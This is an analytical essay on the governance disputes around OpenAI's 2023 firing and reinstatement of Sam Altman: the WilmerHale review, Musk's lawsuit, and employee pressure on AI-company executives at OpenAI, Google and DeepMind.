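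Staff could also reasonably infer something from the board's silence. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain Altman's firing or resign, or else the executive team would quit. The board still gave no written reasons. Suppose an employee first thinks the board is equally likely to have a strong case or a weak one. She expects a board with a strong case to stay silent 20% of the time and a board with a weak case to do so 80% of the time. After the silence, she should lower her estimate of the chance of a strong case from 50% to 20%.

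Her inference was reasonable, but she didn't know that the directors were protecting executives who had complained to them in confidence. If she had known, she might have expected even a board with a strong case to stay silent 70% of the time, and her estimate would have fallen only from 50% to about 47%. Murati could have told the staff why the directors were silent, but did not.

Later testimony has mostly supported the staff's view of the board's competence. Toner acknowledged at the trial that the directors had not let Altman or Brockman give their side beforehand and had not pulled their personnel files, according to Field and Lopatto (2026). The directors also had not asked Microsoft or any other investor for its views. There were reasons to keep the plan secret, and some of these steps would have revealed it. But Sutskever, who helped carry it out, later blamed the board's inexperience,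 and even Aschenbrenner thought that the directors had lost too much trust to continue. The staff were probably right on this point, since people on both sides of the letter agreed about it.

The evidence on Altman's candour has favoured the directors. Murati and Sutskever repeated under oath that they had found him deceptive. Other colleagues have since changed their minds about him or made their doubts public. A former employee who supported Musk's case said in a 2025 declaration that OpenAI's charter and mission had been "used all along as a facade to manipulate its workforce and the public" (Fortune, 2025). Some of the former employees behind that filing had gone to work for competitors. Altman told the jury that he considers himself honest and trustworthy. The jury did not settle the point, because it found that Musk had sued too late. Still, nothing that has come out since 2023 suggests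 that the directors invented their complaint.

The staff's claim that OpenAI could not survive without Altman is harder to judge, because they had the power to make it true. If most of them had been willing to work for Shear for three months, the company would probably have survived. Given their threat to quit, the forecast was accurate, and the directors had to take it seriously. But it was weak evidence that Altman was irreplaceable in any other sense.

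On balance, the signatories had good grounds for saying that the directors had handled the firing badly, but very little basis for saying that the directors were wrong about Altman, since a board can mishandle a justified dismissal. Because the letter offered only one conclusion, the staff's well-founded anger about how the directors had acted also counted as support for reinstating Altman.

### OpenAI's later record

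OpenAI's growth is the most common reason for thinking that the staff made the right choice. By May 2026 it was valued at $852 billion (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*), about ten times the price in the 2023 share sale. This is good evidence that Altman could run a successful company, which even his critics seldom denied, but it doesn't show what the same researchers would have achieved under someone else. It also has little bearing on whether he had told the directors the truth. The directors' legal duty was to a charitable purpose, which a company can neglect while growing very quickly.

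Altman's critics make the opposite mistake when they treat every later scandal as proof that the board was right. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to speak. The company said it had fired them for a "breach of trust", according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Whoever is right, the signatories could not have known about this three years earlier. Altman's reinstatement may also have changed how he and the company behaved, since he had learned that a board could not easily remove him. Nobody knows what would have gone wrong if Shear had run OpenAI or if the staff had moved to Microsoft.

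Later disclosures about events before the firing are more useful. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the New Yorker that the team received between 1% and 2%. Much of the shortfall may have come after the firing in November, so this is only partly evidence about what the directors faced. Murati's written complaints from September 2022 are better evidence, because she made them more than a year before the firing, when nobody yet needed to justify it.

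### Getting a better answer from staff

A board that wants to know what its employees think could start by giving them the reasons for its decision. Staff who have seen some of the evidence are more likely to judge the decision correctly, and a few specific facts can stop a cascade. But disclosure may expose the people who complained, invite a lawsuit, or spread false accusations. As a compromise, the board could let a few employees whom their colleagues trust read the evidence in confidence and report whether it supports the decision. The company would need to choose them before any crisis, and the chief executive's allies would press them for details. Still, such a panel could have told OpenAI's staff, without naming Murati, that there was a serious case for the board's decision.

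A secret ballot deals with fear more directly. If nobody can find out how an employee voted, both penalties in the model disappear, and support for the letter in the invented company falls from 95% to 55%. There is a precedent in Britain, where a trade union must normally hold a secret ballot before it can lawfully call a strike. Somebody outside management would have to run the vote and withhold results from small teams, since it is easy to guess who dissented in a group of four.

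The ballot's main weakness is that anonymous voters commit to nothing. The directors had to judge whether staff would leave, and a named list, despite its faults, is better evidence of that than an anonymous vote. A ballot also can't correct a false story that everyone has heard. It would work best as a check on a public letter, because a large gap between the two results would show the directors how much of the apparent support came from pressure.

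Both sides could also agree to wait before doing anything they cannot undo. The directors could have suspended Altman, and staff could have written a letter that took effect after two weeks. People would have had time to sleep, compare accounts and look at evidence. But a delay helps whoever is better organised, which was Altman, and rivals were already trying to hire OpenAI's researchers. Microsoft would not have waited either. Nadella testified that he had worried that the group would start a new company and wanted to "hang onto the band". Nobody can make employees stay during a pause, so it would have to be short, and the directors would have to offer something in return, such as a date by which they would explain themselves.

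Finally, a ballot could have separate questions on candour, competence and survival. Campbell could then have asked for Altman's return without endorsing his honesty, and Aschenbrenner could have asked the directors to resign without endorsing their replacements. People would not always answer sincerely, since an employee who badly wants Altman back has an incentive to call him candid.

When staff are asked separate questions, the majority's answers can also contradict its conclusion. Suppose staff agree that a dismissal should stand only if the chief executive misled the board and the company can survive without him. A third of them believe both, a third believe only that he misled the board, and a third believe only that the company can survive. Two-thirds accept each condition, but only one-third think the dismissal should stand. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and no way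 of counting the votes removes it. Directors would still have to decide which result to act on. But if OpenAI's staff had been asked separate questions, its directors would have known how many of the people demanding Altman's return also believed that he had been honest with the board.

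## How the dispute was investigated and tried afterwards

OpenAI's staff could not find out whether Altman had misled the board, but two later proceedings might have. In the winter of 2023–24, a law firm with access to the company's documents investigated the firing for the new directors. Many of the same people then testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit, which ended in May 2026 with a verdict about the deadline for suing.

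### The WilmerHale review

Altman had agreed to an inquiry as part of the deal that brought him back. The new board appointed Taylor and Summers to oversee it. D'Angelo, the only remaining director who had voted for the dismissal, was not on their committee. In December 2023 OpenAI announced that Taylor and Summers had interviewed several law firms and chosen Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale, a large American firm.

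OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with the former directors, their advisers and OpenAI's executives. They considered the management and governance problems people had raised with the old board, and some others they found themselves.

WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion and had accurately stated their reasons in public. It also found that they had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". They removed him because trust had broken down, not because of concern about safety, the pace of development, or what OpenAI had told investors and customers. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith but had not foreseen the instability that followed,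 according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

The finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" is much weaker than it sounds. The board could dismiss a chief executive with or without cause, so hardly any conduct would have obliged it to. The finding could be true of a chief executive who had been slightly careless or of one who had lied repeatedly. Most people wanted to know whether Altman's conduct justified his removal, and the summary does not answer that.

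"Breakdown in trust" has a similar problem, because trust can break down when one person lies or when the other is too suspicious. Reporters could repeat the phrase, as Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) did, but could not tell readers which had happened.

When Toner and McCauley criticised Altman publicly in May 2024, Taylor and Summers replied that the review had rejected the idea that a safety concern made it necessary to replace him. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, objected that nobody had claimed this, since the board had fired Altman for a lack of candour. The board's statement did give that reason. The directors later cited safety incidents too, such as the release in India, but mainly as things Altman had failed to tell them.

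### The missing report

Ronan Farrow, who wrote the New Yorker's 2026 investigation with Andrew Marantz, said in Decoder's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that WilmerHale's lawyers had given their findings only orally. By contrast, he said, the inquiries into the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom had ended in published reports. OpenAI's summary mentions only briefings to the committee, though coverage in March 2024 assumed that WilmerHale had written a report that OpenAI was keeping private.

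The New Yorker also questioned the review's scope. As Mowshowitz summarises the article, Altman got Taylor and Summers to drop a promised examination of his past behaviour and to look only at narrow claims of possible crimes. OpenAI describes a far wider inquiry. Mowshowitz calls the review "mostly fake", which seems too strong, because lawyers looking only for crimes would have had little reason to conclude that the directors had acted too quickly. But outsiders can't tell how hard the lawyers looked at any particular allegation.

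Taylor and Summers defended the review in their Economist article, quoted in *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*. They wrote that commissioning it was the first step they took after the old board asked them to serve, and that Toner and McCauley had given it "ample input". That is a good answer to the objection that the lawyers heard only Altman's side, but it does not show what the lawyers made of the input.

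There are ordinary legal reasons to avoid a written report. An opponent in a lawsuit may be able to demand it, and Musk had filed the first version of his suit on 29 February 2024, about a week before the review ended. A detailed account might also have exposed executives like Murati, who had complained about Altman and still worked for him. OpenAI could have protected them by removing names. The legal risk was real, though a board that supervises a charity might reasonably have accepted it.

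Without a written report, people disagree about who heard the findings. Altman told the New Yorker he believed that every director who joined after his reinstatement had received the oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge of the situation called this "an absolute, outright lie". Outsiders have little evidence to judge by, because the source is anonymous and Altman spoke only of what he believed. If the source is right, some of the directors who supervise Altman have never heard what the lawyers learned about him. Some board members told the magazine that continuing doubts could lead to another investigation.

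A published report could have settled several of the disputes that came up again at the trial two years later:

| Open question | What OpenAI published in 2024 | What the lawyers could have checked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did GPT-4 Turbo need a safety review, and did it get one? | Safety concerns did not cause the firing | The DSB's records; the company lawyers' advice on the release |
| Did Altman misquote colleagues to one another? | Trust broke down | Separate interviews with Kwon, Murati, McCauley and the others involved |
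| Did he hide financial interests from the board? | Nothing specific; a stronger conflict-of-interest policy | Board minutes and the startup fund's documents |
| How serious was his conduct overall? | It did not mandate removal | Which allegations held up, and what standard they had to meet |

Readers of a published report could also have seen which claims the evidence did not support. If Lightcap or Kwon had contradicted the second-hand claims in Sutskever's memo, the report would have helped Altman. Without one, he has a vote of confidence but no published finding that he told the truth.

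### Altman's return to the board

OpenAI announced in the same statement that Altman would rejoin the board. It also named three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. The board set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers and a committee on the company's mission.

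These directors would have to judge Altman if anyone accused him again. OpenAI's directors choose their own colleagues, so the new members were chosen by a board that came out of the November settlement. Fortune (2023) wrote at the time that Altman "secured a more favorable board". Taylor and Summers say that the old directors asked them to serve. That is formally true, but the old directors made the choice under the threat that nearly all the staff would leave.

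The new directors knew what had happened to their predecessors. If WilmerHale had told Taylor and Summers that Altman was a habitual liar, they would have had to keep him anyway or risk the same revolt, this time with the $86 billion share sale completed and staff having recently seen how well a threat could work. They therefore had a strong reason to hope for a finding that spared them this choice, though none of this shows that they were Altman's friends.

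The best evidence on the other side is D'Angelo's apparent support for keeping Altman, since Taylor described that decision as unanimous. D'Angelo may have concluded that the complaints were weaker than he had thought, or he may have thought them sound but decided that a second dismissal would wreck the company.

In a passage quoted by Stocktwits' *Larry Summers Resigns From OpenAI Board*, Taylor and Summers added that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. They were well placed to judge, but Altman had a strong reason to be forthcoming during that time, because he had just lost his job for a lack of candour and his new directors were investigating the matter.

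The board has changed since. Simo became an OpenAI executive under Altman. Summers resigned from the board after his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein was published. He was one of only two directors who had overseen the review from start to finish, and when findings exist only in people's memories, a board loses some of them when those people leave.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued over OpenAI's alleged breach of a charitable trust, not over the firing. In a charitable trust, someone gives property for a stated charitable purpose and the recipient must use it for that purpose. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He said Altman and Brockman took a charity built on those gifts and turned it into a business that made them and their investors rich. He also claimed that the two men had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had helped.

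OpenAI's lawyers replied that the gifts came with no conditions, so there was no trust to enforce. They also argued that Musk had supported a for-profit arm when he expected to control it, and was now trying to damage a competitor. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) noted that he had originally pledged $1 billion.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found the evidence unclear but let the trust claim go to trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit company and make the defendants pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. The court could therefore have removed Altman from his job two and a half years after the board tried to do so and failed.

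Altman's honesty came into the case indirectly. Musk said he was responding to the same deceptive conduct that the board had noticed in 2023, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and jurors had to decide which witnesses to believe. Musk's lawyers therefore had good reason to question Toner, McCauley, Murati and Sutskever about the firing. The public learned far more about the events of November 2023 from their sworn testimony and the texts between Altman and Murati than from the review commissioned to examine those events. But a trial is a poor substitute for an inquiry, because the lawyers on each side chose which documents and witnesses to use, and nobody had the job of working out which complaints about Altman were true.

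### A verdict about dates

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of evidence, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the case. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding.

The law gives people a limited time to sue, and Musk filed the federal suit in August 2024. The American Bazaar gives the cut-off dates as 5 August 2021 for the first claim, 5 August 2022 for the second and 14 November 2021 for the third. If Musk knew or should have known of the alleged harm before those dates, he had waited too long. His lawyers put much of the blame on Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which would have been recent enough. OpenAI persuaded the jury that the harm he alleged had started well before then.

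The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports. They did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, whether Altman had lied to his directors, or whether the directors were right to fire him. The jury left the firing undecided because Musk had made no claim about it, not because of timing, since it happened only nine months before he sued.

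Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he called the ruling "a precedent to loot charities". This is hard to accept, because a finding that one donor sued too late does not excuse anyone else's conduct. The appeal also looks difficult, because appeals courts are reluctant to overturn a jury's findings of fact, and DW reports that Gonzalez Rogers noted that the timing was a question of fact. In mid-June, The Next Web (2026) still described Musk's lawyers as intending to appeal. Even if Musk won the appeal, the dispute would resume over his donations and OpenAI's structure, with the firing as background.

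### Who could have gone to court

When a charity neglects its purpose, the public loses out, and American law mostly leaves it to state attorneys general to act on the public's behalf. If anyone could sue, a charity with enemies might spend its money on lawyers. But if the attorney general decides not to act, often nobody else can.

California's attorney general can let a private person, called a relator, sue on the state's behalf. Musk applied to be one and the attorney general turned him down, as OpenAI informed the court in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). That left Musk to sue in his own name as a donor. Donors generally cannot control how a gift is used after they make it unless they attached conditions, which is why the two sides argued so much over whether Musk had attached any to his $38 million.

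In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted OpenAI's new structure, with conditions. OpenAI then accused Musk of trying to "usurp" their authority (Swift, *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states' authority over for-profit transition*, 2025). Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff had already said that the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring*, 2025). OpenAI had the better argument about who should speak for the public, since voters elect both attorneys general and Musk owns a competitor. But the agreement covered how OpenAI would run itself in future and gave the public no ruling on what Altman had told his directors in 2023. California allows its attorney general ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets, so Musk's missed deadline does not bind the state.

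Directors were the other obvious candidates to sue, because as the nonprofit's members they could do so on its behalf. Three of the four who had dismissed Altman gave up that right when they agreed to leave. In the Market Basket case, a judge ruled on the dismissal because it was still in dispute. Nobody needed such a ruling at OpenAI after the settlement. Altman might otherwise have asked for one, but he had his job back.

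Investors in the business controlled by the nonprofit could have sued over their own contracts, but most of the powerful ones wanted Altman to return. The 2025 restructuring gave the commercial company ordinary stockholders. In a Delaware PBC, stockholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. In a company worth $852 billion, 2% is about $17 billion of stock, so Brockman could probably meet the threshold alone, while Sutskever would need other stockholders to join him. The threshold falls to as little as $2 million of stock once a company lists on an exchange. These stockholders could challenge how directors run the company now, but they would have no standing to challenge the nonprofit's 2023 decisions.

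OpenAI's employees had overturned the board's decision, but none of them could have asked a judge to review it, because working for a charity's subsidiary does not give someone the right to enforce the charity's purpose. Former employees who thought OpenAI had betrayed its mission could only file papers in support of Musk. Members of the public have even fewer options, although they can petition an attorney general, as the campaign group Not For Private Gain did.

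OpenAI's planned stock market listing may bring in another regulator. In May 2026, during the trial, Montana's attorney general and nine others asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine OpenAI's filings closely. They were worried about reported overlaps between Altman's personal investments and companies that do business with OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). State pension funds would probably have to buy the shares through index funds. A listed company must disclose its significant dealings with businesses in which its chief executive has a material interest, and investors can sue if it misleads them.

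## How staff have restrained their own executives

OpenAI's employees could put pressure on their leaders at work, though they could not challenge them in court. In 2023 nearly all the employees demanded the return of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, along with Altman. In 2026 a much smaller group objected to how Brockman was spending his own money on politics.

### OpenAI staff and Leading the Future

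Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were early backers of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that started in August 2025. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. The network had $100 million to support AI-friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it thought were holding the industry back, according to Fortune (2025). Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. Leading the Future said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026.

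Some OpenAI employees saw the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation. In May 2026 they had a tense meeting with Chris Lehane, who had helped Altman's campaign to return in 2023 and now ran OpenAI's global affairs. They pressed him to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC, an employee said in Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Staff had also complained about OpenAI's own lobbying, especially its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability.

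OpenAI replied publicly on 1 June in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). The company wrote that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI", that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had any visibility into its operations. It added that groups campaigning on AI should not disguise paid campaigns as grassroots ones (astroturfing). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave employees a preview of the post that day, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), an article about internal Slack messages.

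Several employees were pleased with the statement. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with it and disliked much of what he had heard about Leading the Future. Another researcher, Shantanu Jain, said staff could now show the post to people who work in Congress.

But OpenAI had left out that Lehane advised on setting up the super PAC. People in AI policy also believe that he picked Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked. Nathan Leamer, who runs an affiliated group called Build American AI, had also told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project. He later said that the "corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that it had never received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said that Lehane was no longer involved. Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand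 for Brockman. That would support the funding denial, but it would also show that someone inside the network made little distinction between OpenAI and Brockman.

Ten days after the statement, Brockman wrote to staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that Leading the Future kept reflecting on the company and had become a distraction. He said that he and Anna had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". He never announced this publicly, but the New York Times obtained the message and reported it on 30 September, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

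### Did staff change Brockman's mind?

According to the headline on Lovely's article, employees forced Brockman to back down, but the dates make this less certain. Leading the Future said in February that the second donation would arrive by the end of March. It had not arrived when staff met Lehane in May, so Brockman was already late and may already have had doubts. In an interview that month, he said he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions.

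Brockman had other reasons to avoid more headlines about his money. He was a defendant in the Musk trial that spring, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. But staff may have been complaining well before May, and the reason he gave them for stopping was the effect on people at the company. Probably he was losing enthusiasm anyway, and the complaints gave him a good reason to stop and meant he had to tell his colleagues.

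Employees' donations to a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, probably came too late to influence OpenAI's president. Tech workers and unions launched the group in mid-June with a budget of $5 million (Constantin, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*), and it supports candidates who want stricter safety rules for AI companies. In July, Fearn (2026) reported in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that seven current OpenAI employees had donated more than $215,000. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of that. Wolfe and two other researchers, Gabriel Wu and Julie Steele, gave $5,000 each.

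Guardrails had reported raising about $742,000 by the end of June, so Cerón Uribe and Wu seem to have supplied more than a quarter of its money. Leading the Future's main super PAC had raised about a hundred times as much as Guardrails.

The employees got Brockman to stop giving, at least for the time being, but they didn't stop the super PAC, which was spending millions on at least 48 congressional races in October (Rozen, 2026, *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*). Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders had given it $50 million. The dispute didn't hurt Brockman's career either. By August he was running OpenAI's day-to-day operations while Altman remained chief executive, according to The Verge (cited in Parekh, 2026, *OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO*).

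OpenAI's change of position in Illinois may matter more than the missing $25 million. After the staff complaints, the company stopped supporting the liability bill and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315. Build American AI then endorsed SB 315 too, and Leading the Future publicly supported New York's RAISE Act, a safety law it had previously fought. The group had spent about $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, who co-wrote the law and narrowly lost his primary for Congress. These shifts followed the complaints, but Transformer's reporting does not show that the complaints caused them. Leading the Future also kept funding candidates who oppose strict regulation.

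### OpenAI's "countries plan"

Brockman had apparently met this kind of resistance before. In 2017, when OpenAI was a small nonprofit, its policy adviser Page Hedley presented ways to avoid a global AI arms race. Brockman reportedly proposed nearly the opposite, that OpenAI could make money by playing governments, including China's and Russia's, against one another, perhaps in a bidding war. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the idea as "a prisoner's dilemma" in which every nation would need to fund OpenAI because refusing would be dangerous. The story comes from the New Yorker's 2026 investigation, which PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* summarises. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* gives the date and the internal name, the "countries plan".

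The New Yorker reported that OpenAI executives liked the plan and dropped it only after employees talked of quitting. OpenAI calls this account "ridiculous" and says people merely "batted around" high-level ideas about encouraging countries to cooperate.

The magazine had documents from the time as well as Clark's account, so the discussions almost certainly took place. Clark now works for Anthropic, a competitor, but the documents make it harder to dismiss his account for that reason. Futurism's *Puppet Masters* reported that Aschenbrenner had told a similar story in 2024, but he joined OpenAI years after the events and must have heard it from others. It is less clear how far the plan had got. OpenAI says nobody took it seriously, in which case the employees stopped very little. If the New Yorker is right, a few researchers prevented something that could have made an arms race worse, before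 the company had signed anything or spent any money.

### Google's promise after Project Maven

Google's employees won a larger and more public concession in 2018. Google had a contract to help with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. In June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ended the following year. It then published AI principles and promised in them not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

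The contract was worth a few million dollars a year to Google, which had annual revenue above $100 billion, though leaked emails showed that some executives had hoped it would grow to $250 million a year. The employees changed what Google did, but other contractors, including Palantir, took over the work and the Pentagon still got its software.

Google removed the promise on weapons from its principles in February 2025. Employees had won the promise from management, but management didn't need their agreement to withdraw it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the post announcing the new version and argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments on national security.

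### Google and DeepMind staff since 2024

Later protests at Google have achieved much less. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and California over Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and Google fired about 50 people. The next month about 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, but Google did not end them.

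Some employees have since left. In October, Biddle reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, had resigned from DeepMind over its current military contracts. According to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), the BBC spoke to several workers who had recently resigned or were in dispute with the company over military uses of its technology. After individual resignations like these, managers can no longer keep the employee by reversing a decision.

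Others are trying to get a union recognised in London. The Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite met DeepMind to discuss voluntary recognition, but the meetings went badly. John Chadfield of the CWU said that managers had handed the matter to human resources, who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". On 12 November 2026 the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British public body that handles such disputes. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a report by WIRED. DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides.

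By that account, about 1,000 employees in product-focused roles would be covered. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, puts the number at 1,200 and says a vote is coming soon. The unions need more votes in favour than against, and organisers hope more than half the office will vote. A secret ballot would give outsiders better evidence of what staff think than a public letter does.

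If the unions win recognition, British law will require DeepMind to negotiate with them, but only over pay, hours and holidays. But the organisers want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, for example on technology that could help governments kill civilians indiscriminately. DeepMind could negotiate over salaries and decline to discuss weapons at all. The unions would then have to get the right to refuse work by persuasion or by threatening industrial action, though recognition would make either easier to organise.

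Google has agreed to let a different union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices. It agreed after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*), so this is weak evidence that managers have come to view unions more favourably.

### The letter supporting Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its bans on using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. By 27 February more than 300 employees, most at Google and the rest at OpenAI, had signed an open letter asking their own leaders to support Anthropic and refuse the same demands.

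The signatories understood that Maven had gone ahead without Google because a company that refuses alone loses the contract to a competitor. Each company therefore has a reason to give in if it expects the others to, and the signatories wrote that the Pentagon was relying on the fear that they would. If staff at every major lab could make their employer likely to refuse, each company would risk less by refusing.

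But employees could only promise each other support, and executives made the decisions. The Pentagon ended its work with Anthropic, and OpenAI signed its own agreement almost immediately. Altman said it contained the same two limits, and he tightened the wording on surveillance a few days later after criticism from users and staff. The signatories may have influenced those terms, but they did not get the joint refusal they asked for.

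### When pressure works

| Case | Demand | Staff | Leverage | Response | Did it last? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Countries plan", 2017 | Drop the plan | Unknown | Talk of quitting | Executives dropped it; OpenAI denies it was serious | Apparently |
| Project Maven, 2018 | End the contract and all warfare work | About 4,000 signed; about a dozen resigned | Publicity, resignations | Google let the contract end and promised not to build weapons | The promise lasted until February 2025 |
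| Google and DeepMind, 2024–26 | End military work; recognise a union | About 200 signed in 2024; 1,000 to 1,200 in the proposed union group | Sit-ins, resignations, labour law | Dismissals in America; failed talks in London | Nothing won on military work; ballot pending |
| Letter for Anthropic, 2026 | Refuse the Pentagon's terms together | More than 300 at first | Publicity | OpenAI signed its own agreement | No joint refusal to maintain |
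| Leading the Future, 2026 | Separate OpenAI from the super PAC | Seven known donors; attendance in May unknown | Questions at work, publicity | Company statement; Brockman stopped giving | Still in force that autumn |

How much executives had to give up explains the outcomes better than how many people were involved. Seven donors are well under 1% of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees, and nobody seems to have organised a mass threat to resign over Leading the Future. The second $25 million was less than a thousandth of Brockman's stake in OpenAI, and he saved money by agreeing. The countries plan was still an idea when staff objected. Google gave up a small contract in 2018, but by 2026 military customers were worth far more to AI companies, and refusing them could anger a government that also regulates the companies.

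Staff also have more leverage when they can work elsewhere, as OpenAI's staff could when they threatened to join Microsoft. An OpenAI researcher who disliked Brockman's politics could apply to Anthropic, which had given at least $40 million to a group on the other side of the dispute over state AI laws. DeepMind employees who object to all military work have fewer good options among the leading labs, because OpenAI has its own Pentagon agreement and even Anthropic refused only certain uses.

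Publicity makes it harder for a company to do nothing, particularly one about to sell shares. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting* treated the 1 June statement as a reaction to outside attention, which was probably at least half of the explanation. Reporters had been asking Lehane about the super PAC for weeks. But publicity was also intense in February, when OpenAI signed with the Pentagon anyway, so it seems to work mainly when the company gives up little by conceding.

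Staff also have an easier time when leaders disagree among themselves. Lehane told reporters that OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics" of Leading the Future, and Brockman also had reservations, so staff were pushing executives towards something they already partly wanted. At Google, Hassabis had once been the obvious ally for anyone who opposed military work, since DeepMind had reportedly made a ban on military use a condition of its sale to Google in 2014. After he put his name to the new principles, employees had no comparable ally in the leadership.

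None of these conditions protects the people who apply the pressure. According to Scripps News, the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026 said the company had put its corporate interests before safety when it removed them.

### Should staff have this power?

Nobody elected the employees of AI companies, and many of them are rich. Cerón Uribe gave at least $428,000 to two super PACs and three candidates, which is more than most people could give in a lifetime. One of DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn that they had joined because AI was helping authoritarian regimes, and counted the United States among them. Americans elected that government, and someone who thinks voters should settle defence policy can reasonably object when engineers in London try to withhold the tools. Employees who wanted their company to drop its safety rules would have the same leverage, because they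 could threaten to leave for a less careful competitor.

Employees often know about a plan when nobody else does. Staff objected to the countries plan in 2017, but the public first heard of it in 2024, so no regulator, journalist or voter could have opposed it at the time. Sneha Revanur, who founded the AI policy group Encode, told Fearn that the people building the technology have "the greatest visibility into current risks and capabilities". She also thought it a good sign that OpenAI's staff felt able to oppose their leaders openly.

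Neither the staff nor the Brockmans were elected, and both put money into the Leading the Future dispute. Knowing about the technology does not make the staff right about politics, but the Brockmans had spent over a hundred times as much as the seven employees gave Guardrails. The Brockmans had also given to MAGA Inc., a super PAC supporting President Trump, which brought their total to $50 million, according to Mission Local. Bruce Freed, who heads the Center for Political Accountability, a nonprofit that tracks corporate political spending, argues that boards should consider the risk to a company when its executives' political donations overlap with its business. OpenAI's directors have given no public sign of doing so, and employees raised the issue instead.

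How much the objection matters depends on what staff demand. An engineer who refuses to work on a weapon decides only for herself. If she and her colleagues make the company cancel a contract, they also decide for staff who wanted to do the work, and they should expect people to ask how many agree with them. DeepMind's ballot would at least show how many staff support the union.

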